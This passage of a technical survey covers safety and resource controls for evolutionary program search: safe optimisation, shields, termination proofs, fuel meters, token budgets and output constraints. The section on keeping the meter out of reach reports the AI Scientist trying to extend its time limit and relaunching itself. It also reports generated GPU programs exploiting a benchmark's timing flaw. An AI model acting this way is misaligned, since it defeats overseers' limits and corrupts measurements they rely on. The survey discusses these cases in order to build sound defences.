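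They also proved that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and gets as close as the user likes to the best reachable one. The proof assumes that the maximum rate is correct, that the noise is bounded, and that the user knows a limit on how complicated the function is. In a trial on recorded data from 351 stimulations of injured rats, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable region, while an algorithm with no safety rule soon chose a harmful configuration. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) built on SafeOpt to tune a small four-rotor drone's controller, starting from one they knew was safe.

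SafeOpt assumes that the machine does not change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) treats time as an extra input to the model, so the certified region can shrink as well as grow. This method was safer than SafeOpt on synthetic data and stayed safe in a realistic case study of gas compressors.

### Are evolutionary algorithms safe?

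SafeOpt is not an evolutionary algorithm, and its grid becomes unmanageable with more than a few parameters. Kim and colleagues tested whether evolutionary algorithms could do the same job by comparing two of them with SafeOpt and three of its relatives. One of the two ignored safety, and the other added *violation avoidance*, a 2009 method that rejects a new candidate if the nearest one already tested was unsafe.

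Kim and colleagues gave each algorithm 100 evaluations to find the highest point of a function of two variables, starting from 2 or 10 safe seeds. They repeated each experiment 20 times. One function had a single peak, and only the top 5% of settings were safe. The other had four peaks, with the top 35% or 25% of settings safe.

On the single hill with a safety budget of zero, only SafeOpt and one closely related algorithm reached the top efficiently. They had an advantage because Kim and colleagues gave them the true maximum slope. On the four peaks, the same two algorithms hardly improved on their seeds. The function is very steep at the edges of the grid, so the maximum slope for the whole grid was much too cautious for the gentler slopes around the peaks.

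When the seeds were split between two of the lower peaks, both evolutionary algorithms could find the highest peak, even across an unsafe region. But they generally made more unsafe evaluations than the SafeOpt family. With a budget of zero unsafe evaluations, violation avoidance did very badly on this function because its runs ended early. When all the seeds lay on one isolated peak, no algorithm escaped it.

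Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general but could become so with a screening step such as violation avoidance. This seems to overrate violation avoidance. At the start of a run, every tested setting is a safe seed, so the tested setting nearest to any candidate is always safe and the method rejects nothing. It can reject candidates only after the first unsafe evaluation, which is too late if no unsafe evaluations are allowed.

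### An evolution strategy with a safe region

Uchida and colleagues gave an evolutionary algorithm a safe region of its own. They started from CMA-ES, a widely used method for tuning numbers. CMA-ES draws each generation of candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of settings, ranks them by score, and then moves and reshapes the cloud to favour the better ones. The safe version changes this process as follows:

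1. Centre the first cloud on the best safe seed and shrink it so that about 90% of its candidates should fall within that seed's safe distance.
2. Estimate the maximum rate by fitting a Gaussian process to the last five generations and finding its steepest slope.
3. Draw a safe region around each recent safe candidate, with a radius equal to its margin divided by the estimated rate.
4. Sample new candidates, and move any that land outside all of these regions to the nearest point inside one.
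5. Test the candidates and update the cloud using the settings actually tested.

In the vibration example, a candidate 4 units from the tested setting would move back to 1.5 units. If some candidates still prove unsafe, the algorithm raises its estimate of the rate. When half a generation is unsafe, the estimate rises by a factor of about 3.2, which cuts every radius to less than a third.

Uchida and colleagues tested this on four standard functions with 5 and 20 settings, running 50 trials of each. In one experiment the limit applied to a single setting, and safe CMA-ES made a median of zero unsafe evaluations on every function, while ordinary constraint handling and violation avoidance kept making them throughout. However, safe CMA-ES needed almost twice as many evaluations in the worst case. In another experiment, where combinations of settings that scored poorly were unsafe, it made some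 unsafe evaluations early in two of the 20-setting problems, probably because it had too little data to estimate the rate.

All these tests used noiseless, artificial functions. Relying on an estimated rate is also less safe than relying on a known one. If the vibration reading changes by 2 per unit near the seed and by 4 per unit a little further out, the early tests won't reveal the difference. The algorithm refits its estimate after every generation and raises it while data are scarce, but it may detect the steeper stretch only by testing a setting there, and that setting may be unsafe.

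*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to on/off choices, such as which drugs to include in a combination. The distance between two candidates is the number of switches on which they differ. If a safe candidate has a margin of 3 and flipping a switch can change the safety value by at most 2, the search may flip one switch but not two. The researchers tested problems with 10, 25 and 50 switches, and stopped any run that reached 100 unsafe evaluations. When better scores lay close to the safety limit, constraint handling and violation avoidance reached that cap, while the new method found the best safe solution in almost all settings.

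This method is unsuitable for a budget of zero because it keeps searching even when the estimated rate is so high that no new candidate qualifies. The algorithm lowers the estimate until the neighbours of at least one tested candidate qualify. If the candidates were being tested on a patient, the right response would be to stop.

### Where the maximum rate comes from

SafeOpt's guarantee can also fail in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that programmers usually replace the proven width of the model's ranges with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with this rule, 2,862 runs tested an unsafe setting, compared with none when they used the proven width.

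The proven width depends on the limit set on the function's complexity. When Fiedler and colleagues set this limit to 2.5 instead of the true value of 10, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. As far as they know, no one can currently derive the limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings using only the maximum rate of change and a bound on the noise, as in the second row of the table above. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but cannot cause an unsafe test. In an evolutionary system, the same check could screen candidates from any source, including a language model.

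Safety then depends on two numbers that engineers can at least understand. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter account for control engineers, suggests deriving the rate from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from tests on the real machine is circular when no test is allowed to fail, because those tests already have to be safe.

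### Taking over before the limit

The methods so far are for deciding whether a test may begin. If the test can be interrupted, the designer can also let a doubtful controller run and have another take over before it does harm. The best-known design that does this is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor switches to the simple one when necessary. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. In an evolutionary system, the evolved controller takes the complex role and can change in every generation without anyone having to prove anything about it.

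The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough to keep the vibration reading from passing the limit of 10. Suppose the reading can rise by 0.5 per second, and the simple controller needs four seconds to stop the rise. The monitor then has to switch at 8, because if it switched at 9.9, the reading could reach 11.9. If the monitor checks the reading only once a second, the threshold has to drop to 7.5, because the reading could rise by another 0.5 between checks.

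Calculating that threshold requires a model of how quickly the system can become unsafe, a monitor with a known delay, and a recovery action that works from any state the evolved controller might leave the system in. A drone that has flipped over near the ground may have no such action, however good its simple controller is. Software that only returns an answer is easier to protect, because nothing happens until someone uses the answer. For example, a program can check whether a list is in order and, if not, sort it again with a slower, proven method. A later section covers similar fallbacks for calls to language models.

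### Shields

Simplex switches to another controller, whereas a *shield* blocks or replaces individual actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Opening the inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent has to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

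If the valve opens at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank can reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close, so a monitor that intervened only at 99 would be too late. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres.

A computer can find such rules automatically by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It first marks every state that breaks the specification as lost. It then also marks every state from which the environment can force a loss, whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

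The model behind the game can be crude. It needs the flow rates and the valve's timing, but not the heater's energy use, which the agent can learn. The parts it does include must cover everything the environment might do. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could reach 102.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model for small grid-world games with a single command. This works because the game is a program with known rules. For a real tank, someone still has to write the model and justify its flow rates.

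### How a shield can hide an unsafe program

Suppose an evolutionary search produces two valve controllers and tests both behind a shield that replaces unsafe actions. One controller checks the water level and keeps the valve closed above 93 litres. The other lacks this check and tries to open the valve, but the shield keeps it closed. The valve behaves identically in both cases, so the controllers get the same score. A search that favours short programs, as FunSearch does, will tend to select the one without the check. After enough generations, the search may have no programs left that are safe without the shield.

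Alshiekh and colleagues describe a similar effect in reinforcement learning. If an agent receives the reward for the action that the shield substituted, unsafe choices can become part of its best strategy. Punishing the agent for these choices discourages them but does not guarantee that it stops making them. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training. According to the documentation of the 2026 shielding tool's experiments, one benefit of a shield is that the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid danger. This saves effort, but the agent may never learn to avoid danger on its own.

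Safe CMA-ES also replaces unsafe candidates, but it avoids this problem by moving each one before the test and recording the score under the new setting. The winning setting is therefore one that it tested. A shield, by contrast, usually leaves the program unchanged and credits it with the result of the corrected actions.

The simplest remedy is to log every intervention and store the count with the candidate's score. The designer can then use the count to break ties or subtract a penalty for each intervention, although a heavy penalty may push the search further from the limit than necessary. Running the finalists in a simulator with the shield off also makes sense.

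A designer may still rely on the shield permanently, which is reasonable if the shield is simple and its model is sound. The shield and its model are then part of the trusted base. Anyone who moves the evolved controller to a different tank has to compute a new shield for that tank's capacity, valve and flow rates, even if the controller needs no changes.

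## Making sure evolved programs halt and stay within budget

Most evolved programs have to return an answer and stop, though some, such as a valve controller, must keep running for as long as the equipment is in use. A program that should stop but never does can hold up a whole search. No checker can decide for every program whether it halts, so designers restrict the language, require a proof that each program halts, or cut off any run that takes too long. Language restrictions take the least work to check but exclude the most programs. A cutoff works on any program, but it acts only during the run and may leave the system without an answer.

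### Loops with a fixed limit

The simplest restriction bans recursion and loops without a fixed limit. It allows a loop over each item in the cache, because the number of items sets the limit before the first pass begins, but not a loop that runs until the score stops improving. Anvil relies on this rule. A later section covers the Linux kernel's more elaborate check for small programs that users load into it.

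Programmers can usually make an open-ended loop satisfy the rule by adding a limit. For example, "repeat until the score stops improving" becomes "repeat up to 500 times, ending early if the score stops improving". The two versions give the same result whenever 500 passes are enough.

Early genetic programming mostly avoided the problem of programs that never halt, because its programs were trees of operations and a computer that works through a finite tree once has to finish. John Koza allowed loops in a block-stacking task in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, but he capped each loop at 25 iterations and all the loops in a program at 100 combined.

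Trees without loops cannot express every algorithm. Teller (1994), in *Turing completeness in the language of genetic programming with indexed memory*, proved that this limitation disappears when the tree can read and write a row of numbered memory cells. If the system runs the same tree repeatedly, each run can carry out one step of a longer computation and store the result for the next. The halting problem then returns, because the steps may go on forever. But the repetition happens outside the evolved tree, so the system can count the runs and stop at a limit.

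### Recursion on shrinking data

Recursion can also be safe if the input shrinks with each call. To add up a list of five numbers, a function can add the first number to the result of calling itself on the remaining four. The next call is on three numbers, and so on until the list is empty. This is *structural recursion*, in which a function may call itself only on a part of its input.

*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposed a programming language built on this rule, and *Total Functional Programming* (Turner, 2004) developed the idea further. The language is *total*, meaning that every program halts with a result on every input. Basic operations must therefore always return a value, and Turner sets 0/0 to 0. Another rule bans certain self-referring data types that would allow endless recursion. The compiler can enforce these rules from the program text, without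 a proof from the programmer.

Some familiar algorithms break the rule and need rewriting. The fast way to compute *x* to the power *n* halves *n* at each call, but for whole numbers the rule allows only a step from *n* to *n* − 1. Turner instead converts *n* to a list of binary digits and recurses on the list, which takes ten steps for *n* = 1,000 because 1,000 has ten binary digits. Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already fit the rule, and that many others can be rewritten without becoming slower. The estimate comes from one person's experience with human-written code, so it may not hold for evolved code.

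A cruder method works for any algorithm with a known limit on its number of steps. The programmer adds an input that starts at the limit and goes down by one with each call. The program then recurses on that number, which satisfies the rule whatever the rest of the program does.

### Why a total language cannot run itself

An *interpreter* is a program that takes the text of another program and an input, and runs that program on the input. Every outer loop needs an interpreter or something equivalent to run its candidates. Turner points out that no total language can express its own interpreter, and etorreborre (2012) retells the argument in a blog post.

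Suppose every program in a total language has a code number, and suppose the language contains an interpreter, eval(*c*, *n*), that returns whatever program number *c* returns for input *n*. Then the language also contains this program:

```
evil(n) = 1 + eval(n, n)
```

Let *e* be the code number of evil. By definition, evil(*e*) equals 1 + eval(*e*, *e*). Since eval(*e*, *e*) is the result of running evil on *e*, evil(*e*) equals 1 + evil(*e*), which no number satisfies. An ordinary language avoids the contradiction because evil(*e*) runs forever. In a total language, evil(*e*) must return a number, so eval cannot exist.

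The theorem that a total language cannot have a self-interpreter assumes that the interpreter receives programs as numbers or plain syntax trees. Evolutionary systems store candidates as text or trees, so the theorem applies to them. In 2016, Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg surprised specialists with a self-interpreter for a total language. *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Andrej Bauer, 2016) showed that their definition of a self-interpreter was loose enough for practically any total language to have one.

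A self-improving system therefore can't keep all its code in one total language and also evolve the part that runs candidates. Turner suggests a series of languages, each able to interpret the ones below it. A compiler for a total language can be written in that language, because it translates programs without running them. An interpreter can also be written in the language it interprets if it takes a third input, the number of steps it may simulate, and returns either the answer or a message that the steps ran out. In the argument above, evil(*e*) would then use up its steps and return a harmless value.

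### Ranking functions

The standard proof that a loop without a fixed limit terminates uses a *ranking function*, which assigns a whole number to each state of the program. The number must be at least zero whenever a pass begins, and every pass must lower it.

Suppose a counter starts at 100, a loop runs as long as the counter is above zero, and each pass lowers it by at least 1, or by more depending on the data. The counter is a ranking function. After *k* passes it is at most 100 − *k*, which proves both that the loop halts and that it takes at most 100 passes. The minimum drop is essential, because a quantity that halves at every pass (1, ½, ¼ and so on) always falls but never reaches zero.

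Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give a loop that halts but has no such simple ranking function:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x − y
    y = y + 1
```

If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, *x* takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and the loop ends after seven passes. Since *x* rises at first, it is not a ranking function. No formula of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* works either. Each pass lowers the formula by *ay* − *b*, so if *a* is not zero, some values of *y* make it rise instead. If *a* is zero, the formula depends only on *y*, which grows with every pass, so a formula that falls on every pass will be below zero for large *y*, even if *x* is still positive.

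The proof needs two phases. In the first, −*y* falls by 1 on every pass until it is negative. From then on *y* is positive, so *x* falls by at least 1 on every pass until the loop ends. The proof assumes the numbers never grow too large for the computer to store.

For some loops, nobody has found a proof that they always halt. The Collatz loop takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists the question of whether every starting number reaches 1 as open, alongside a September 2026 proof that a positive fraction of them do so quickly. Computers have confirmed that every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ reaches 1, which includes every positive 64-bit number. A gate could therefore accept this loop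 for positive 64-bit inputs, provided the program can store the larger numbers that come up.

### Getting a language model to find the proof

A program that always halts has at least one ranking function, the number of loop passes remaining. The difficulty is finding a formula for it. Li and colleagues' tool, Rainfall, has a language model propose a formula by filling in four marked slots around the loop. The slots hold code that records the ranking value before and after each pass, and statements that the value has fallen and is still within bounds.

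The model's output then goes through three checks. The first compares the code outside the slots with the original. This catches changes like one in the paper, where the model replaced "x = x − y" with "x = x − 1", which made the proof easy but irrelevant to the original program. The second confirms that the statements cover everything a ranking function requires. In the third, an established verification program tries to prove the statements for all inputs. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times.

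Rainfall found verified ranking functions for 333 of 358 C programs, 22 more than PROTON, the winner of the 2026 termination competition. Together, the two solved 346. At least three of Rainfall's failures were false rejections caused by the verifier's time limit. In these cases, the model had found a valid ranking function, but the verifier could not confirm it within 60 seconds, though it could when given ten minutes.

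The results may overstate how well the method would work as a gate for evolved code. Every program in the benchmark had one loop and was known to halt, but a search also produces programs that don't halt, and Rainfall may use its whole allowance on each of those before giving up. Successful proofs took about a minute on average and cost roughly 1.5 cents in model fees. At that rate, checking a million candidates would take nearly two years on one machine and cost about $15,000. These proofs are therefore better suited to finalists than to every candidate.

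### Bounding the cost before the run

A program can halt but take too long to be useful. Three nested loops of 1,000 passes each take one second at a billion steps a second. A single mutation that wraps them in a fourth such loop can raise the total to 10¹² steps, which take about 17 minutes.

When every loop has a fixed limit, the gate can multiply the limits of nested loops and reject any program whose total is too high. This total is a *static* bound, meaning the gate calculates it from the program's text without running the program. It often overestimates how many times the code runs. If the outer loop counts from 1 to 1,000 and the inner loop runs only up to the outer loop's current number, the bound is a million, but the inner code runs 500,500 times.

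The overestimate can be much larger when an operation usually takes few steps but occasionally takes many. Suppose a program stores items in an array, and when the array is full, it creates one twice as large and copies everything across. Counting each write or copy as one step, most insertions take one step, but the 513th takes 513. An analysis that assumes a full copy every time gives a bound of about 500,000 steps for 1,000 insertions, while the true total is 2,023.

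*Amortised analysis* gets a better bound by treating the cheap operations as if they saved up for the expensive ones. The savings are a number called the *potential*, here defined as twice the number of items minus the capacity. There are two cases:

- If the array has room, an insertion takes 1 step and raises the potential by 2.
- If it is full with *m* items, an insertion takes *m* + 1 steps, and the potential goes from *m* to 2, a change of 2 − *m*.

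In both cases the steps plus the change in potential add up to 3, so over *n* insertions the total steps plus the total change equal 3*n*. The potential starts at −1, for an empty array with room for one item, and is positive after every insertion. The total change is therefore positive, so the total steps are less than 3*n*. For 1,000 insertions the potential rises by 977, so the insertions take exactly 3,000 − 977 = 2,023 steps.

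This bound applies to the whole series of insertions, so a program that must respond to each one within 100 steps would still miss its deadline on the 513th.

### Automatic resource analysis

Someone had to think of the right potential for the array. Jan Hoffmann and co-authors developed tools that find one automatically for many programs. Their approach, *automatic amortised resource analysis*, builds on a 2003 method by Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost.

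The tool treats the potential of each item in a program's data as an unknown and solves for the smallest values that cover the program's steps. Suppose a program joins list A to list B, then joins the result to list C. Joining two lists means copying the first, at one step per item. The program copies each item from A twice and each item from B once, so an item from A needs a potential of at least 2 and an item from B needs at least 1. The smallest values give a bound of twice the length of A plus the length of B. If A has 100 items and B has 50, the bound is 250 steps, exactly the number the program takes.

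Real programs produce hundreds of such conditions, but each one is a linear inequality, and computers can solve large systems of linear inequalities quickly. The solution also serves as a certificate, because a gate can check it by substituting the numbers into the inequalities, without repeating the search. Hofmann and Jost's method could only find bounds proportional to the size of the data. Hoffmann and co-authors extended it to polynomials, such as the square of a list's length or the product of two lengths. If a program's actual resource use has some other form, or depends on arithmetic that the tool cannot analyze, the tool may find no bound and reject the program even if it uses few resources.

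### From steps to seconds

All these methods count steps, but the time a step takes can vary. Suppose a loop makes 100 passes, and each pass does ten processor cycles of arithmetic and reads one number from memory. The read might take 4 cycles if the number is in the processor's cache and 200 if it is not. The loop then takes between 1,400 and 21,000 cycles.

Engineers who write software for aircraft and cars need an upper limit on how long a program can take to run, called the *worst-case execution time*. An analysis tool limits how many times each loop can repeat, uses a model of the processor to work out how long each block of instructions can take, and then finds the slowest path through the program. For one loop, the bound falls from 21,000 cycles to 1,596 if the tool can prove that the loop always reads the same number and that the number stays in the cache after the first pass.

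The model has to match the hardware closely. On some processors, a cache hit can make the whole program slower by changing the order in which later instructions run, so the tool can't simply assume that each read takes as long as possible. Other programs that share the cache can also evict the number between passes. Tight bounds are feasible on simple processors that run one task at a time, but usually not on a busy data-centre server. Timing the program a thousand times doesn't give a reliable bound, because the slowest run observed may not be the slowest possible.

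### Meters and fuel

A meter counts the resources a program uses and stops the program at a set limit. The simplest meter, *fuel*, is a count of the steps the program has left, and the program stops when the count reaches zero.

| Meter | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Seconds | The operating system ends the program |
| Memory quota | Bytes in use | Requests for more memory fail, or the operating system ends the program |
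| Fuel in WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs | Instructions | The software running the program stops it with an error |
| Gas on a blockchain such as Ethereum | Operations, each at a set price | The network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee |
| Caps on language-model use | Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and calls | A gateway refuses the next call |

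Blockchains need gas because every full node in the network repeats the same computation, so one endless loop could stall them all.

Fuel makes any program halt, including the Collatz loop, because the remaining fuel is itself a ranking function. It starts at a known number and falls with every step. This guarantee holds only if each step finishes. A program waiting for a network reply uses no fuel, so a designer also needs a time limit.

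A program that runs out of fuel may not produce a usable answer. A sorting program may leave the list half sorted, and a program that was updating a file may leave it half written. A full cache still has to evict something when its evolved rule runs out of fuel, so the surrounding code needs a default, such as LRU, to ensure that an item is always chosen.

A fuel limit also gives the same result every time, unlike a time limit. A candidate that needs 58 seconds on an idle machine may fail a one-minute limit on a busy one. If selection depends on elapsed time, some candidates survive only because the machine was less busy when they ran.

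A static bound covers every input and adds nothing to the running time, but it may rule out a program because of a worst case that never occurs. A runtime meter stops only the runs that exceed the budget, but it adds some overhead to every run. A meter is enough during a search, where stopping a run loses one candidate. In a network router or an aircraft, a cut-off may itself be a failure, so the program needs a static bound before deployment.

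### Keeping the meter out of reach

If the limit is set in the code that the search edits, the search can raise it. This happened with the AI Scientist, a 2024 system in which language models wrote and ran machine-learning experiments. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a commentary from the same year, quotes the developers' account of it. When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. One run relaunched itself repeatedly until a person stepped in, and another filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved copies of its work.

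The time limit that the AI Scientist tried to extend was apparently inside the experiment script, which it was supposed to edit. In the released code, the program that launches the script has its own timeout, which the AI Scientist apparently can't change. Only this outer timeout can support a guarantee. A candidate's own usage figures also can't be relied on for a guarantee, as the cache rules that under-reported their memory use showed.

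A meter outside the evolved code can still fail if it doesn't measure all of the work. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that learned to write faster programs for graphics processors. Early in training, 82 of 250 generated programs exploited a flaw in how the benchmark measured running time, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour from coding agents and introduces a sandbox to resist it. A meter should therefore cover everything a candidate can start, including other processes, and stop all of it at the limit.

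### What a time limit selects for

A step limit can favor programs that scale badly, even when the meter enforcing it is sound. Suppose two candidates process *n* items. One takes *n*² steps, and the other takes 5 million steps to build an index and then 10 steps per item. If the search tests them on 1,000 items with a limit of 2 million steps, the first passes because it needs 1 million, and the second fails because it needs just over 5 million. In use, with 100,000 items, the first would take 10 billion steps and the second 6 million.

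How the search scores timed-out runs also affects which programs it selects. For example, a test set might have ten inputs, five of them hard. One candidate finishes all ten and averages 70 points. Another averages 90 on the easy inputs and times out on the hard ones. If the evaluator averages only the finished runs, the second candidate wins, and the search rewards programs for timing out on hard inputs. If a timeout counts as zero, the second candidate averages 45 and the first wins.

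A third effect can arise when any run under the limit gets full marks. Successful candidates may use more and more of the allowance, because extra work can improve the answer and never lowers the score. They may then fail on a slightly slower machine or a slightly larger input. Recording how much fuel each candidate uses, and preferring the one that used less when two scores are similar, counteracts this. Testing on two sizes of input would expose the first effect, as would rerunning a sample of rejected candidates with ten times the fuel.

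### Budgets for tokens and model calls

Some evolved programs are agents, which call a language model repeatedly and use tools such as web search. Their main cost is usually the model calls. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports in which an agent overran its budget. The largest overrun cost one user about $2,150. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step, were the most common pattern in the paper's wider catalogue. Because Khan searched for such reports, the cases show that overruns recur across many systems but not how often they happen.

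Khan found that a four-line counter was enough to keep a single agent within budget, with no overspending in 30 trials. Several agents sharing a budget are harder to control. Suppose $1 is left and two agents are each about to make an 80-cent call. If both check the balance before either has paid, both calls go ahead and the total is $1.60. In Khan's test, a counter that let agents check the balance at the same time overspent in all 30 trials, while one that allowed only one agent at a time to check and update it never did. Khan also wrote a Rust version in which the compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice.

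The usual remedy is to reserve budget before each call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that modify themselves, reserves the most a call could use and corrects the amount afterwards. If it can't tell how much a call used, it counts the maximum. It also counts each agent's use against the budget of every agent it descends from, so an agent can't gain budget by creating others.

Reservations need a reliable maximum cost. Khan's default estimate was four to six times the actual cost, so it could block calls that the budget would have covered. The maximum may also be wrong for models that reason before answering, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover. Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit for these models.

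Retries can defeat a budget if each new attempt gets a new allowance. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, consider attackers who plant long texts or false error messages in an agent's tools to make it waste tokens. Their system routes every call through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. The gateway limits the number of model and tool calls, the time each call may take and the size of tool results. Each subtask gets its token budget once, however often the agent retries or changes its plan. After an interruption, the agent can draw only on a recovery pool that all subtasks share and that is never refilled. The guarantee assumes that the gateway is intact and counts tokens correctly.

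An evolutionary search needs a cap on the whole run as well as on each candidate. If each of 1,000 candidates may make 100 calls of up to 10,000 tokens, every candidate can stay within its limit while the search uses a billion tokens.

Stating a budget in the prompt does not ensure that a model stays within it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight, and that allowing more tool calls does not by itself improve results. *R³-Bench* (2026) reports that models struggle to divide one budget of tokens or tool actions among several problems.

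In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models at each step of a task to estimate how much more budget they would need, or to report that the task had become impossible. In all four test environments, every model underestimated its needs more often than it overestimated them. On tasks that ended in failure, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget. Newer models may make better estimates.

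Even with warnings this late, stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This looks worthwhile for a search that discards most of its candidates anyway. But if the runs stopped by mistake are mostly those of agents that start slowly and do well later, early stopping has the same bias as a short time limit.

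## Enforcing output formats and other contracts

A program can halt, stay within its budget and still return an answer that is useless or wrong. Suppose an evolved assistant has to turn the request "Book 30 minutes with Leo at 2 pm" into an instruction for a calendar program. The calendar can't act on a friendly sentence, and it will carry out a well-formed instruction even if the duration is wrong.

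Many evolved programs get answers from a language model, and nobody can prove in advance what it will write. A designer can still restrict what the model can write, or check each answer before anything uses it.

### Six checks, from syntax to contract

The checks below run from weakest to strongest. Each answer in the last column passes the check in its row and every check above it, but fails the next one.

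| Check | What it requires | Answer that fails only at the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text is valid JSON, a common format for structured data | `["Leo", "14:00", 30]` |
| Type | The value is a record with named fields | `{"who": "Leo", "start": "14:00"}` |
| Schema | The fields are "who" and "start", which hold text, and "minutes", which holds a whole number | `{"who": "Leo", "start": "2ish", "minutes": 30}` |
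| Grammar | The start time is two digits, a colon and two digits | `{"who": "Leo", "start": "14:00", "minutes": -30}` |
| Refinement type | "minutes" is a whole number from 1 to 480 | `{"who": "Leo", "start": "14:00", "minutes": 180}` |
| Full contract | The person, time and duration match the request | None: the same record with 30 minutes passes everything |

A refinement type is an ordinary type plus a condition on the value. Real tools often combine several rows. For example, a JSON schema can include number ranges and text patterns.

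The first five checks need only the answer. Checking the full contract also requires the request, and no simple program can tell whether a record matches a request in ordinary English. Full contracts are more practical when the input is formal, such as a program or a table of numbers.

The 180-minute mistake is real. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small language model wrote calendar instructions for 200 requests while software forced every answer to fit the schema. All 200 answers were valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 failures, the duration was the only error.

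### Blocking tokens or checking the finished answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoder picks one. *Constrained decoding* sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to a valid answer to zero, then scales up the others to add up to 1. *Rejection sampling* lets the model finish, checks the whole answer, and draws a new one if the check fails.

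Rejection sampling and constrained decoding can give very different results. Suppose "minutes" must be a whole number, but the model writes 0.5 (for half an hour) 90% of the time and 30 the other 10%. Rejection sampling discards every 0.5 and always ends with 30, after ten attempts on average. A constrained decoder allows "0", because zero is a whole number, and then blocks the decimal point, so the number ends there. It needs only one attempt, but it sets the meeting length to zero minutes 90% of the time.

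Rejection sampling preserves the model's relative preferences among valid answers, which constrained decoding may distort. But rejection sampling wastes computation on invalid samples. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that fewer than 1% of samples pass in many structured tasks. They also note that constrained decoding sometimes never finishes, for instance when the model keeps opening brackets.

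Their own method, CARS, combines the two. It records each beginning that cannot lead to a valid answer and subtracts its probability from later draws. In the example, a single 0.5 would rule out "0." permanently, so every later draw would give 30. In some of their tests, a simpler adaptive method still rejected over 99% of its samples after 1,000 draws, while CARS had lowered the rate to between 70% and 95% after 100. CARS also produced more varied samples than constrained decoding, which helps an evolutionary search that needs many different candidates from one prompt.

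*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) describes another hybrid, which tests individual tokens only as the decoder proposes them and corrects the distortion with weights. It runs faster with stronger models because they propose fewer invalid tokens.

Constrained decoding can enforce types as well as syntax, which helps when the output is itself a program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. In one example, the variable "num" holds a number, and the model has just written "parseInt(num". Because parseInt takes text, continuing with ", 10)" gives valid syntax but the wrong type. Their decoder searches for operations that turn a number into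 text, finds ".toString()", and allows that instead.

This more than halved compilation errors in newly written and translated code. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% for new code and 37% for repairs of code that did not compile. Generation took about 40% to 50% longer. Some errors remained because, after the decoder blocked the token the model would otherwise have produced, the model sometimes generated aimless text until it hit the length or time limit.

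### What constraints do to accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Ray tested three small models on five kinds of simple problem and found that enforcing a schema raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100% but cut the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Much of this loss had no practical effect, because software could not read many of the correct answers from the unconstrained runs. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

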